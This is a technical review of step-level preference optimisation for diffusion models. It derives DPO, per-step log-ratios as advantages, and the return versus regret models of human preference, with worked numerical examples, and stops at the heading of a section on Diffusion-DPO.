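# Step-level preference optimisation for diffusion models using per-step advantages

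## Background: denoising steps, preferences and the reference model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps until an image, a video or a robot's next movement remains. Step-level preference optimisation methods train these models on human comparisons. A person picks the better of two finished results, and the method converts that choice into a training signal for each step that produced them. Many of these methods rely on a per-step advantage, which measures how much one step improved the expected quality of the finished result.

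Developers train diffusion models on preferences because ordinary training teaches a model only to imitate its data. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes text-to-image models whose pictures are technically plausible but miss an artistic nuance or part of a complex prompt. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, a widely used image generator, applied preference training to their large base models.

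### The denoising chain

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave diffusion models the form that most later work builds on. It begins with forward noising, which involves no learning. Starting from a clean sample $x_0$, a fixed procedure mixes in a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

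The constant $\alpha_t$, slightly below 1, sets how much of the previous sample survives. Because a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, a single formula leads straight from the clean sample to any noise level:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t.$$

Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and increased the noise variance $1-\alpha_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02. With those values, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains in $x_T$.

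Generation runs in the opposite direction. It draws $x_T$ as pure noise and then makes $T$ denoising steps, each of them a draw from a Gaussian distribution:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt or other input and $\theta$ is the weights of a neural network. The network determines the mean $\mu$, while the designer fixes the variance $\sigma_t^2$ in advance. In practice the network estimates the noise in $x_t$, and we calculate the mean from that estimate. Ho and colleagues train the network by drawing a random image, noise level and $\epsilon$, building $x_t$ with the formula above, and penalising the squared error between $\epsilon$ and the network's estimate. The whole sequence from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is a trajectory. Because $t$ counts down, the "early" steps are the noisy ones with large $t$.

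Current samplers skip most of the thousand noise levels. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) say in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that samplers usually take 20 to 50 steps.

Every method in this field depends on the fresh noise added at each step, because that noise gives the step a probability. Some fast samplers set $\sigma_t$ to zero, so each $x_t$ has exactly one successor and training has no alternatives to make more or less likely. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a 20-step sampler with the noise switched on. Flow models, a closely related class of generators, also need this noise. *GARDO* (2025) treats both classes in one framework by running them with a random sampler.

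The denoising loss is a poor guide to what people like, and Ho and colleagues' results hint at this. They trained one model on the exact bound on the data's likelihood and another on the plain squared error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the model trained on the exact bound had slightly better likelihood but an FID of 13.51, against 3.17 for the model trained on squared error. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Better likelihood can therefore come with worse visible quality, which is one reason to train on a separate measure of quality.

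### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a system that acts step by step and receives rewards. The standard way to describe such a task is as a Markov decision process, which specifies what the system observes, what actions it can take, what happens after each action and what reward it receives. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) described denoising in these terms as follows.

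| Element | In a diffusion model |
|---|---|
| Initial state | a prompt and a draw of pure noise $x_T$ |
| State | the prompt $c$, the time $t$ and the noisy sample $x_t$ |
| Action | the next sample, $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | the Gaussian step $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
| Transition | deterministic: the chosen $x_{t-1}$ becomes the new sample and the clock moves on by one |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ for the step that yields the finished sample, zero for every other step |

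After the initial noise is drawn, all the randomness comes from the policy. Papers number the denoising steps differently. Yang and colleagues, for example, count up from the noise, so their step 0 is the noisiest.

A simpler mapping treats the entire image as one action, but this requires the probability of the finished image, $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$. That probability is an integral over every trajectory that could have ended in the image, and computing it exactly is intractable. Earlier methods replaced it with a reward-weighted denoising loss, which, according to Black and colleagues, optimises the real objective only very approximately. Splitting generation into steps avoids the integral because each step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so its log-probability has a short formula. *VGGRPO* (2026), a method for video generation, relies on the same property and adds that the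 reward can be any black box, without a gradient.

Robot control adds an outer loop around the denoising steps. In *DIA*'s (2026) formulation, a diffusion policy takes $K$ denoising steps to produce one movement. The robot carries it out, the surroundings change, and a new chain starts from fresh noise. The last denoising step of each chain receives the environment's reward, and the other steps receive zero.

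Four quantities on this decision process recur throughout the subject. The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory. With a single reward at the end it equals $r(x_0, c)$. The *value* of a noisy sample is the return to expect from it on average if the policy $\pi$ carries on from there:

$$V^\pi(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x_0, c) \mid x_t, c\big].$$

The *action value* is the same expectation once a particular next step has been taken:

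$$Q^\pi(x_t, x_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(x_0, c) \mid x_{t-1}, c\big].$$

The old sample $x_t$ has dropped out of the right-hand side, because what happens after the step depends only on where the step led. For every step but the last, the action value of a step is therefore just the value of the sample it reaches. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(x_t, x_{t-1}) = Q^\pi(x_t, x_{t-1}) - V^\pi(x_t).$$

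Suppose the images a model would make from some $x_t$ score 6.0 on average, and after one step the average rises to 6.3. The advantage of that step is 0.3. The advantage averages to zero over the steps the policy might take from $x_t$, so it measures how good a step is relative to the alternatives from the same starting point. A trajectory that ends in a poor image can still contain steps with a positive advantage.

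These definitions refer to the policy that generates the samples and leave out any penalty for departing from a reference model. Several methods include this penalty in the value. For the optimal policy, the resulting advantage equals a scaled log-ratio between the trained model and the reference.

### From comparisons to scores

The reward $r$ has to come from somewhere, and people find it easier to compare two results than to put a number on one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one item to another depends on the difference of their scores:

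$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(r(x^w, c) - r(x^l, c)\big), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The superscripts mark the winner and the loser. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

One can fit a scorer, also called a reward model, by minimising $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(r(x^w, c) - r(x^l, c))$ over a set of labelled pairs. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this amounts to matching the scorer's predicted win rates to the observed ones. If seven raters in ten prefer the first image, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. If a pair has only one vote, training keeps widening the gap unless other data or a limit on training stops it,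 because no finite gap predicts a win with certainty.

The model simplifies preferences heavily by giving each item a single score. Single scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences, in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They also do not fit a population whose tastes conflict, a problem Liu and colleagues list among the field's open challenges.

### The reference model and direct preference optimisation

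Maximising a learned score without restraint tends to end badly, because the scorer is reliable only on samples like those it was trained on. The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x, c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

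The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over samples from the trained model, of the log-ratio $\log\big(p_\theta(x \mid c)/p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\big)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model's outputs in the region where the scorer is accurate and prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

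This objective has an exact solution. The best possible model reweights the reference by the exponential of the reward:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, c)/\beta\big).$$

The partition function $Z(c)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference model, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible images, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference model produces each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model produces the better image 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 10$, it does so 52 per cent of the time, close to the reference, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never produces the worse image. A small $\beta$ therefore increases reward but reduces diversity, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* lists unstable training and exploitation of the scorer's flaws as further drawbacks.

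For real images $Z(c)$ is out of reach, since it averages over everything the reference model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. They solved the equation above for the reward:

$$r(x, c) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

In the two-image case with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62 and the partition term $\beta \log Z$ is 0.62, which returns the rewards 1 and 0. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards. Both images answer the same prompt, so the same partition term appears in each reward and subtraction removes it:

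$$r(x^w, c) - r(x^l, c) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{p^*(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}.$$

Putting the trainable model $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$ and fitting it to the labels gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right),$$

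averaged over the labelled pairs. No separate scorer is necessary, because the log-ratio itself plays the part of the score. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution costs nothing in generality. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model, and every such group of rewards contains one that a log-ratio can express.

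The gradient of the loss raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight that is largest when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found in their experiments that language models could degenerate without this weight. They developed DPO for language models of up to 6 billion parameters, where the probability of a complete answer is easy to compute.

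### The log-ratio of one denoising step

For a diffusion model the probability of the complete answer is the integral that nobody can evaluate. A single step poses no such problem. The trained model and the reference use the same variance, so the normalising constants of the two Gaussians cancel and the log-ratio reduces to a difference of squared errors:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)} = \frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

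It is positive when the sample lies closer to the trained model's mean than to the reference's.

In a one-dimensional example, a denoising step starts from a noisy sample $x_t$ and has $\sigma = 0.2$. The reference mean is 0.8, and training has moved the model's mean to 0.9. Two candidates for the next sample, both drawn from this $x_t$, are 1.0 and 0.5, and 1.0 is the winner.

| Candidate | Squared error, reference | Squared error, trained | Log-ratio |
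|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.08 = 0.375 |
| Loser, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | (0.09 − 0.16) / 0.08 = −0.875 |

The log-ratios differ by 1.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the argument of the sigmoid is 0.125, which gives the winner a 53 per cent chance of being preferred and a loss of about 0.633. Before training, the two means were the same, so both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2$, or 0.693. With $\beta = 1$, the same movement would have reduced the loss to 0.252. When the pull to the reference is strong, a small departure from it is therefore enough to fit the label.

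The partition term cancels because both candidates come from the same $x_t$. In a denoising step, the state includes the noisy sample as well as the prompt, and each state has its own partition function. If the two steps started from different noisy samples, their partition terms would be different unknown constants and would not cancel.

The gap between the log-ratios equals $(\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}})(x^w - x^l)/\sigma^2$, so training pushes the mean in the direction from the loser to the winner, and it keeps pushing after the mean has passed the winner. In the example, the loss falls to 0.474 at a mean of 1.2, where the winner is only as probable as under the reference, so the whole improvement comes from making the loser less likely. Because the gap is divided by $\sigma^2$, the same movement of the mean changes it more at steps with little noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the same positions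 would give log-ratios of 1.5 and −3.5, four times as large.

### One label for many steps

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and both models start from the same noise. The log-ratio of a whole trajectory is therefore a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)}.$$

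*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) observes that the direct way to apply DPO would be to compare two entire trajectories. This is impractical because training would have to hold 20 to 50 intermediate images in memory together with their gradients. Yang and colleagues measured about 6 gigabytes for each, even with a memory-saving form of fine-tuning, and more than 100 gigabytes in total. Existing collections of labelled images also contain only the finished pictures, without the noisy samples that led to them, so an exact loss would have to average over every trajectory that could have ended in each picture, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out.

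More memory would not show how much each step contributed to the result. Comparing two trajectories constrains only the sum of the steps' contributions. A gap of 1.25 could come from one step or from twenty steps that contribute 0.0625 each, and the loss would be identical. Basic reinforcement learning has the same problem, since the simplest estimator that Black and colleagues use multiplies the gradient of every step by the same final reward. Asking people to judge the intermediate samples is impractical because the early ones look like static, and Yang and colleagues consider the task extremely hard even for an experienced expert. Training each step with its own loss solves the memory problem, but the person has given only one judgement, and this method needs one for each of the 20 to 50 steps.

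## What a preference label is assumed to measure: total reward or the sum of advantages

A preference label records which image a person preferred but not why, so a training method has to assume what the choice reflects. The Bradley-Terry model leaves that assumption to the designer, because it works with any choice of scores. Most work on learning from preferences scores a trajectory by its return. A newer proposal uses the sum of the advantages of its steps, which suits step-level training because each step has its own advantage.

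### Two models of the same choice

Researchers developed both models for tasks such as steering a simulated vehicle, where people compare two short segments of behaviour. A segment $\sigma$ consists of states $s$ and actions $a$. The return model applies Bradley-Terry to the rewards collected within each segment:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big).$$

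Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the return model leaves out too much. For example, if a vehicle loses one point per move until it reaches its goal, a segment with two moves towards the goal and a segment with two moves away from it both have a return of −2. The return model therefore predicts an even split, although most people would presumably prefer the first segment.

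Their alternative scores a segment by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma}\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big] = -\sum_{\sigma} A^*(s,a),$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^* - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^*\Big).$$

The stars refer to the best possible policy, with no penalty for departing from a reference model. No action can improve on that policy, so $A^*$ is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the vehicle example, the two moves away from the goal have a total regret of 4, and the two moves towards it have a total regret of 0. The regret model therefore gives the segment that moves towards the goal a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

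If each action has only one possible outcome, the sum simplifies to $V^*(\text{start})$ minus the return minus $V^*(\text{end})$. Regret therefore depends on the segment's start and end states as well as its return. It also requires the rater to recognise good behaviour on sight. When outcomes depend on chance, the rater is supposed to judge the decision rather than the luck, so buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake even if the ticket wins.

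Knox and colleagues also proved that, given unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model, a learner can always recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The return model lacks this guarantee when labels contain no randomness, when trajectories can differ in length, or when segments have a single step and the discount on future rewards is unknown. Denoising has a fixed number of steps and needs no discount, so only the first case could matter for diffusion models.

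### What people do when they compare trajectories

Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid to find out which model better describes people's preferences. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions expressed points as dollars. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

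Cross-entropy loss measures how well each model predicted the answers, and lower is better. Random guessing gives 0.69, while the return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to assigning the answer a person gave a probability of roughly 54 and 57 per cent, respectively. The regret model therefore described the answers better, but both models left much of the variation between answers unexplained.

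A second analysis isolated what the return model ignores by comparing pairs with the same difference in return. Participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the vehicle's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. When training data were scarce, rewards learned under the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the return model, but with larger training sets both always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the return model, which did worse than random driving without that part.

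Participants' preferences can be influenced, however. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to shift people's preferences towards one model or the other without changing the game's rewards, and compared each group with a control group.

| What the experiment changed | People per group | Shift towards returns | Shift towards regret |
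|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each segment's return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate return or regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slight, not significant |

Rewording the question is the simplest of these interventions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups chose the path with better immediate outcomes or the one reflecting better decision-making. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two rewordings had a significant effect in its intended direction, and one unintentionally shifted people towards regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired the participants who had to learn a second game. They also note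 that, in that experiment, the regret model fitted even the untrained control group's preferences better than the return model fitted those of the return-trained group.

When people's preferences matched a preference model more closely, the model did not always learn a better reward. People trained to judge by returns did so more consistently, but the return model still learned comparatively poor rewards from their answers. The researchers attribute this to that model's identifiability problems.

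All of this evidence comes from small groups of people watching vehicles on grids. They could see where each segment started, which moves the vehicle made and where it stopped. Someone comparing two finished images sees none of the denoising steps and does not know what the starting noise could have become. The studies support regret as a description of how people judge visible behaviour, but give little reason to expect that it also describes how they judge images.

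### Learning an advantage and treating it as a reward

If people judge by regret, a method built on the return model will learn the wrong quantity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines how much harm this does. The return and regret models both sum a function over the steps of each segment, so when the labels follow regret, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage, even if the developer calls it a reward.

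Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so the best attainable total is also zero, and a policy reaches it by choosing the best action each time. Learning can also become easier, because the information needed to act well arrives immediately instead of at the end. In tests on 100 small grid tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage than from the true reward.

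Estimation errors cause trouble mainly when the best action in a state no longer scores exactly zero. A policy may then loop to collect a spurious positive reward, or end the task early to avoid a negative one. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 experiments on 90 grid tasks with simulated regret-based labels. Treating the estimate as a reward changed performance in 75 of them, and the sign of the best available loop correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73. This particular failure does not carry over to a denoising chain, which cannot return to an earlier state or stop early because the clock $t$ falls by one at every step.

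The same paper reinterprets the scorers used to train chatbots by treating a complete answer as a single action. We can read an image scorer the same way, with the prompt as the state and the whole image as the action. The advantage is then $r(x_0, c)$ minus a quantity that depends only on the prompt, so comparing two images for the same prompt gives the same result whether we use advantage or reward. The distinction starts to matter when we divide generation into steps.

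### Why the log-ratio is an advantage

For a denoising chain with a KL penalty, the advantage of each step has an exact formula. The derivation works backwards from the finished sample. Let $V^*(x_t)$ be the best expected outcome from a noisy sample $x_t$, counting the final reward minus the penalties still to come:

$$V^*(x_t) = \max_p\; \mathbb{E}_p\Big[r(x_0, c) - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{t} \log\frac{p(x_{k-1}\mid x_k, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{k-1}\mid x_k, c)} \,\Big|\, x_t\Big].$$

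Unlike the values in the grid experiments, this one includes the pull to the reference model. For a finished sample nothing remains to be done, so $V^*(x_0) = r(x_0, c)$. At any earlier point, the model should choose the next step to maximise the value of the sample it reaches, minus the penalty for that step:

$$V^*(x_t) = \max_p\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[V^*(x_{t-1})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_t, c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t, c)\big).$$

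This is the penalised problem that Rafailov and colleagues solved for complete answers, with $V^*(x_{t-1})$ in the place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \frac{1}{Z(x_t)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\,\exp\big(V^*(x_{t-1})/\beta\big).$$

Substituting it back shows that the maximum equals $\beta \log Z(x_t)$. The partition term is therefore the value of the state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

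$$\beta \log\frac{p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)} = V^*(x_{t-1}) - V^*(x_t) = A^*(x_t, x_{t-1}).$$

The last equality holds because taking a step to $x_{t-1}$ is worth exactly what $x_{t-1}$ is worth. When we add up the advantages along a trajectory, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^*(x_t, x_{t-1}) = r(x_0, c) - V^*(x_T).$$

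*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) shows that the result also holds for language models, where each step adds a token, and proves that rewards and optimal action values correspond one to one. *TreeBoN* (2024) uses partial sums of log-ratios to estimate how good an unfinished answer will be once complete. For a diffusion model, the partial sum from $x_T$ down to $x_t$ is $V^*(x_t) - V^*(x_T)$, the change in value so far.

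The identity holds for the optimal model $p^*$, but training produces a model $p_\theta$ that only approximates it. A denoiser with a fixed variance generally cannot match $p^*$ exactly, because $p^*$ multiplies a Gaussian by $\exp(V^*/\beta)$, and the product is a Gaussian of the same variance only if $V^*$ is linear in $x_{t-1}$. The match can still be close when steps are small and the value changes smoothly.

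### Same noise, different noise

The return model compares $r(x_0^w, c)$ with $r(x_0^l, c)$. By the telescoping sum, the regret model compares the same two rewards after subtracting from each the value of the noise its sample started from. If both samples come from the same $x_T$ and the same prompt, these values are equal and cancel, so the two models make identical predictions. Knox and colleagues noted this special case for any deterministic task in which both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end.

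The return and regret models can predict opposite preferences when two images start from different noise. Suppose the first image scores 6.3 and started from noise with a value of 6.5, while the second scores 6.0 and started from noise with a value of 5.0. The return model gives the first image a 57 per cent chance of being preferred. The regret model gives it only 23 per cent, because its advantages sum to −0.2 and those of the second image sum to +1.0. To judge the images this way, a rater would have to know how each score compares with the value of the starting noise, which can't be seen in the finished images.

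Many methods use a loss that compares two sums of log-ratios, each representing $r(x_0, c) - V^*(x_T)$. Under the return model, this loss is correct when both samples start from the same noise, but otherwise it omits the difference in $V^*(x_T)$. Winners will then tend to come from favourable noise, and the loss credits the denoising steps with quality that was already likely at the start. The size of this error depends on how strongly $x_T$ determines the result. If the noise added during denoising dominates, $V^*(x_T)$ varies little between samples and the error is small.

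### A good first step on a losing path

Even with agreement about complete trajectories, we still don't know which steps were good. For example, a process might have two steps, $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that chooses between two options with equal probability at each step. The first step leads to branch A or branch B. The second step ends in a reward of 2 or 0 from A, and in a reward of 1 from B whichever option is chosen.

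The value of a state is the logarithm of the average of $\exp(V^*)$ over its two successors:

$$V^*(A) = \log\frac{e^2 + e^0}{2} = 1.434, \qquad V^*(B) = 1, \qquad V^*(\text{start}) = \log\frac{e^{1.434} + e^1}{2} = 1.240.$$

Branch A is worth more than its average reward of 1 because the trained model can learn to favour the outcome with reward 2. Subtracting values gives the advantage of each step.

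| Path | First step | Second step | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 2 | +0.194 | +0.566 | +0.760 | 2 |
| A, then 0 | +0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | 0 |
| B, then 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 1 |

Each sum is the reward minus 1.240, so both preference models give the same probabilities. The path "A, then 0" loses to "B, then 1" with a probability of 0.731. It loses only because of its second step, since its first step was the better one, with an advantage of +0.194 against −0.240. D3PO, the method of Yang and colleagues, applies the preference between the finished samples to every step, so it would discourage the move to A after this comparison.

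Averaging over many comparisons does not fully fix this. If the reference model generates the paths, those through A beat those through B exactly half the time, so copied labels make the two first steps look equally good, even though their optimal log-ratios differ by 0.434.

The size of an advantage also depends on which value we use:

| Definition of value | $V(A)$ | $V(B)$ | $V(\text{start})$ | First step to A | First step to B |
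|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy with KL penalty | 1.434 | 1 | 1.240 | +0.194 | −0.240 |
| Average under the reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal policy without penalty | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The sums for "A, then 0" and "B, then 1" differ by 1 under all three definitions. A label comparing two complete paths from the same start therefore cannot show which definition, if any, the rater had in mind. A paper that reports "the advantage" of a denoising step needs to state which definition it uses.

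### Contrastive Preference Learning

Enough whole-path labels can still determine the step advantages. Comparing the two endings of branch A many times shows a gap of 2 between their log-ratios. Because the probabilities of the two endings must add up to one, the log-ratios must be 0.566 and −1.434. Comparisons between A and B then determine the first step's log-ratios in the same way.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, built a general training method on this principle. Earlier methods based on regret had to estimate optimal values for a reward that kept changing during training, and they had worked only on simple grid tasks. Hejna and colleagues replaced each advantage in the regret model with its formula in terms of the policy. Their main version rewards randomness instead of penalising distance from a reference, so its advantage is a scaled log-probability.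 Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use the version with a reference model. Written for complete denoising trajectories without a discount, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w\mid x_t^w, c)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l, c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l\mid x_t^l, c)}\right).$$

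This is DPO applied to two whole trajectories. If we derive the formula from returns, both trajectories must start from the same noise so that the difference in their starting values cancels. Deriving it from regret removes this requirement, because the rater is assumed to account for the value of the starting point already. Hejna and colleagues show that ordinary DPO is the special case of one-step segments that begin in the same state.

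They proved that this method learns the optimal policy if it has unlimited regret-based preferences. Even with little data, any policy it learns is optimal for some reward, because the policy's action probabilities add up to one in every state. But that reward may be spread over the steps, so an imperfectly trained diffusion model may not be optimal for any reward that scores only the finished image.

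With finite data the loss can have many minima. Hejna and colleagues give an example in which a state offers three actions and the data contain comparisons of only the first two, which win equally often. The policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) then have the same loss, although the second usually takes the action that was never compared. They address this by giving the losing segment less weight, which favours policies that keep a high probability on actions in the data.

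The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks and segments of 64 steps. With one comparison for every two segments and direct readings of the robot's state, the method beat earlier approaches on five of the six tasks. When the policy received images instead, the method roughly matched a baseline that learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning. It trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million. A simulated expert generated the preference labels according to regret, so the results show that the method works when labels reflect regret, as it assumes.

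Results with human labels were less consistent. The method outscored its rival by 109.1 to 88.6 on a simulated hopping task, but lost by 48.3 to 71.6 on a walking task. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not have followed regret, because one person produced them using a planned set of rules. They also list memory use as a limitation, the same problem that makes trajectory-level DPO impractical for image models.

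### A theorem about video frames

*Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that appears to justify using advantages for diffusion models in general. Under this theorem, the Bradley-Terry model on total rewards is equivalent to the regret model on summed advantages for any two videos made from the same prompt. The proof uses the telescoping sum, and no condition about shared noise appears.

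The theorem lacks this condition because its "timesteps" are video frames. A state consists of the prompt and all the frames so far, and an action adds the next frame. Before the first frame, the state is just the prompt, so all videos for a given prompt start in the same state and their starting values cancel. The theorem is sound for frames apart from a missing discount factor in one equation, which doesn't matter when future rewards are not discounted. But a denoising trajectory starts from the prompt and a particular $x_T$, so two trajectories with different initial noise start in different states. The theorem therefore does not establish the equivalence for denoising steps.

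Treating the draw of $x_T$ as an additional first step from a common state would make the advantages add up correctly, but the log-ratio of that step would not match its advantage. The trained model and the reference draw their noise from the same distribution, so this log-ratio is always zero, even when some noise leads to a much higher expected reward than other noise.

Cheng and colleagues train on pairs in which a real video is the winner and a damaged copy, for example one with reversed or shuffled frames, is the loser. Their method compares the model's denoising losses on the two videos, so it does not use frame-level probabilities either. In a study with 30 participants, the average rating rose from 3.12 to 3.82 out of 5 with this method, and to 3.27 with ordinary fine-tuning on real videos. This is evidence for the choice of training pairs, but it does not test the theorem.

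The paper also defines its advantages under the reference model, which changes their relation to the log-ratio. *TokenRatio* (2026) gives the same formula for the action values of language models:

$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s, a) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(a\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \beta\log Z(s).$$

Here $\beta \log Z(s)$ is larger than the average value under the reference model, and the advantage becomes the scaled log-ratio plus $\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p^*)$ for that state. The optimal policy also differs, because each step is chosen as if the reference model will take all later steps. In the two-branch example, this policy does not favour A or B at the first step and achieves a penalised reward of 1.217, slightly below the optimum of 1.240.

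## Applying one label to every denoising step

The simplest way to turn one judgement into a signal for 20 to 50 steps is to copy it to every step. If a person prefers one finished image to another, every step that led to the winner counts as better than the corresponding step that led to the loser. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, both from 2023, work this way, and one or both are usually baselines for later step-level methods. Diffusion-DPO trains on existing collections of labelled images, while D3PO generates its own images and keeps the intermediate samples.

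### Diffusion-DPO: from a whole trajectory to a single step

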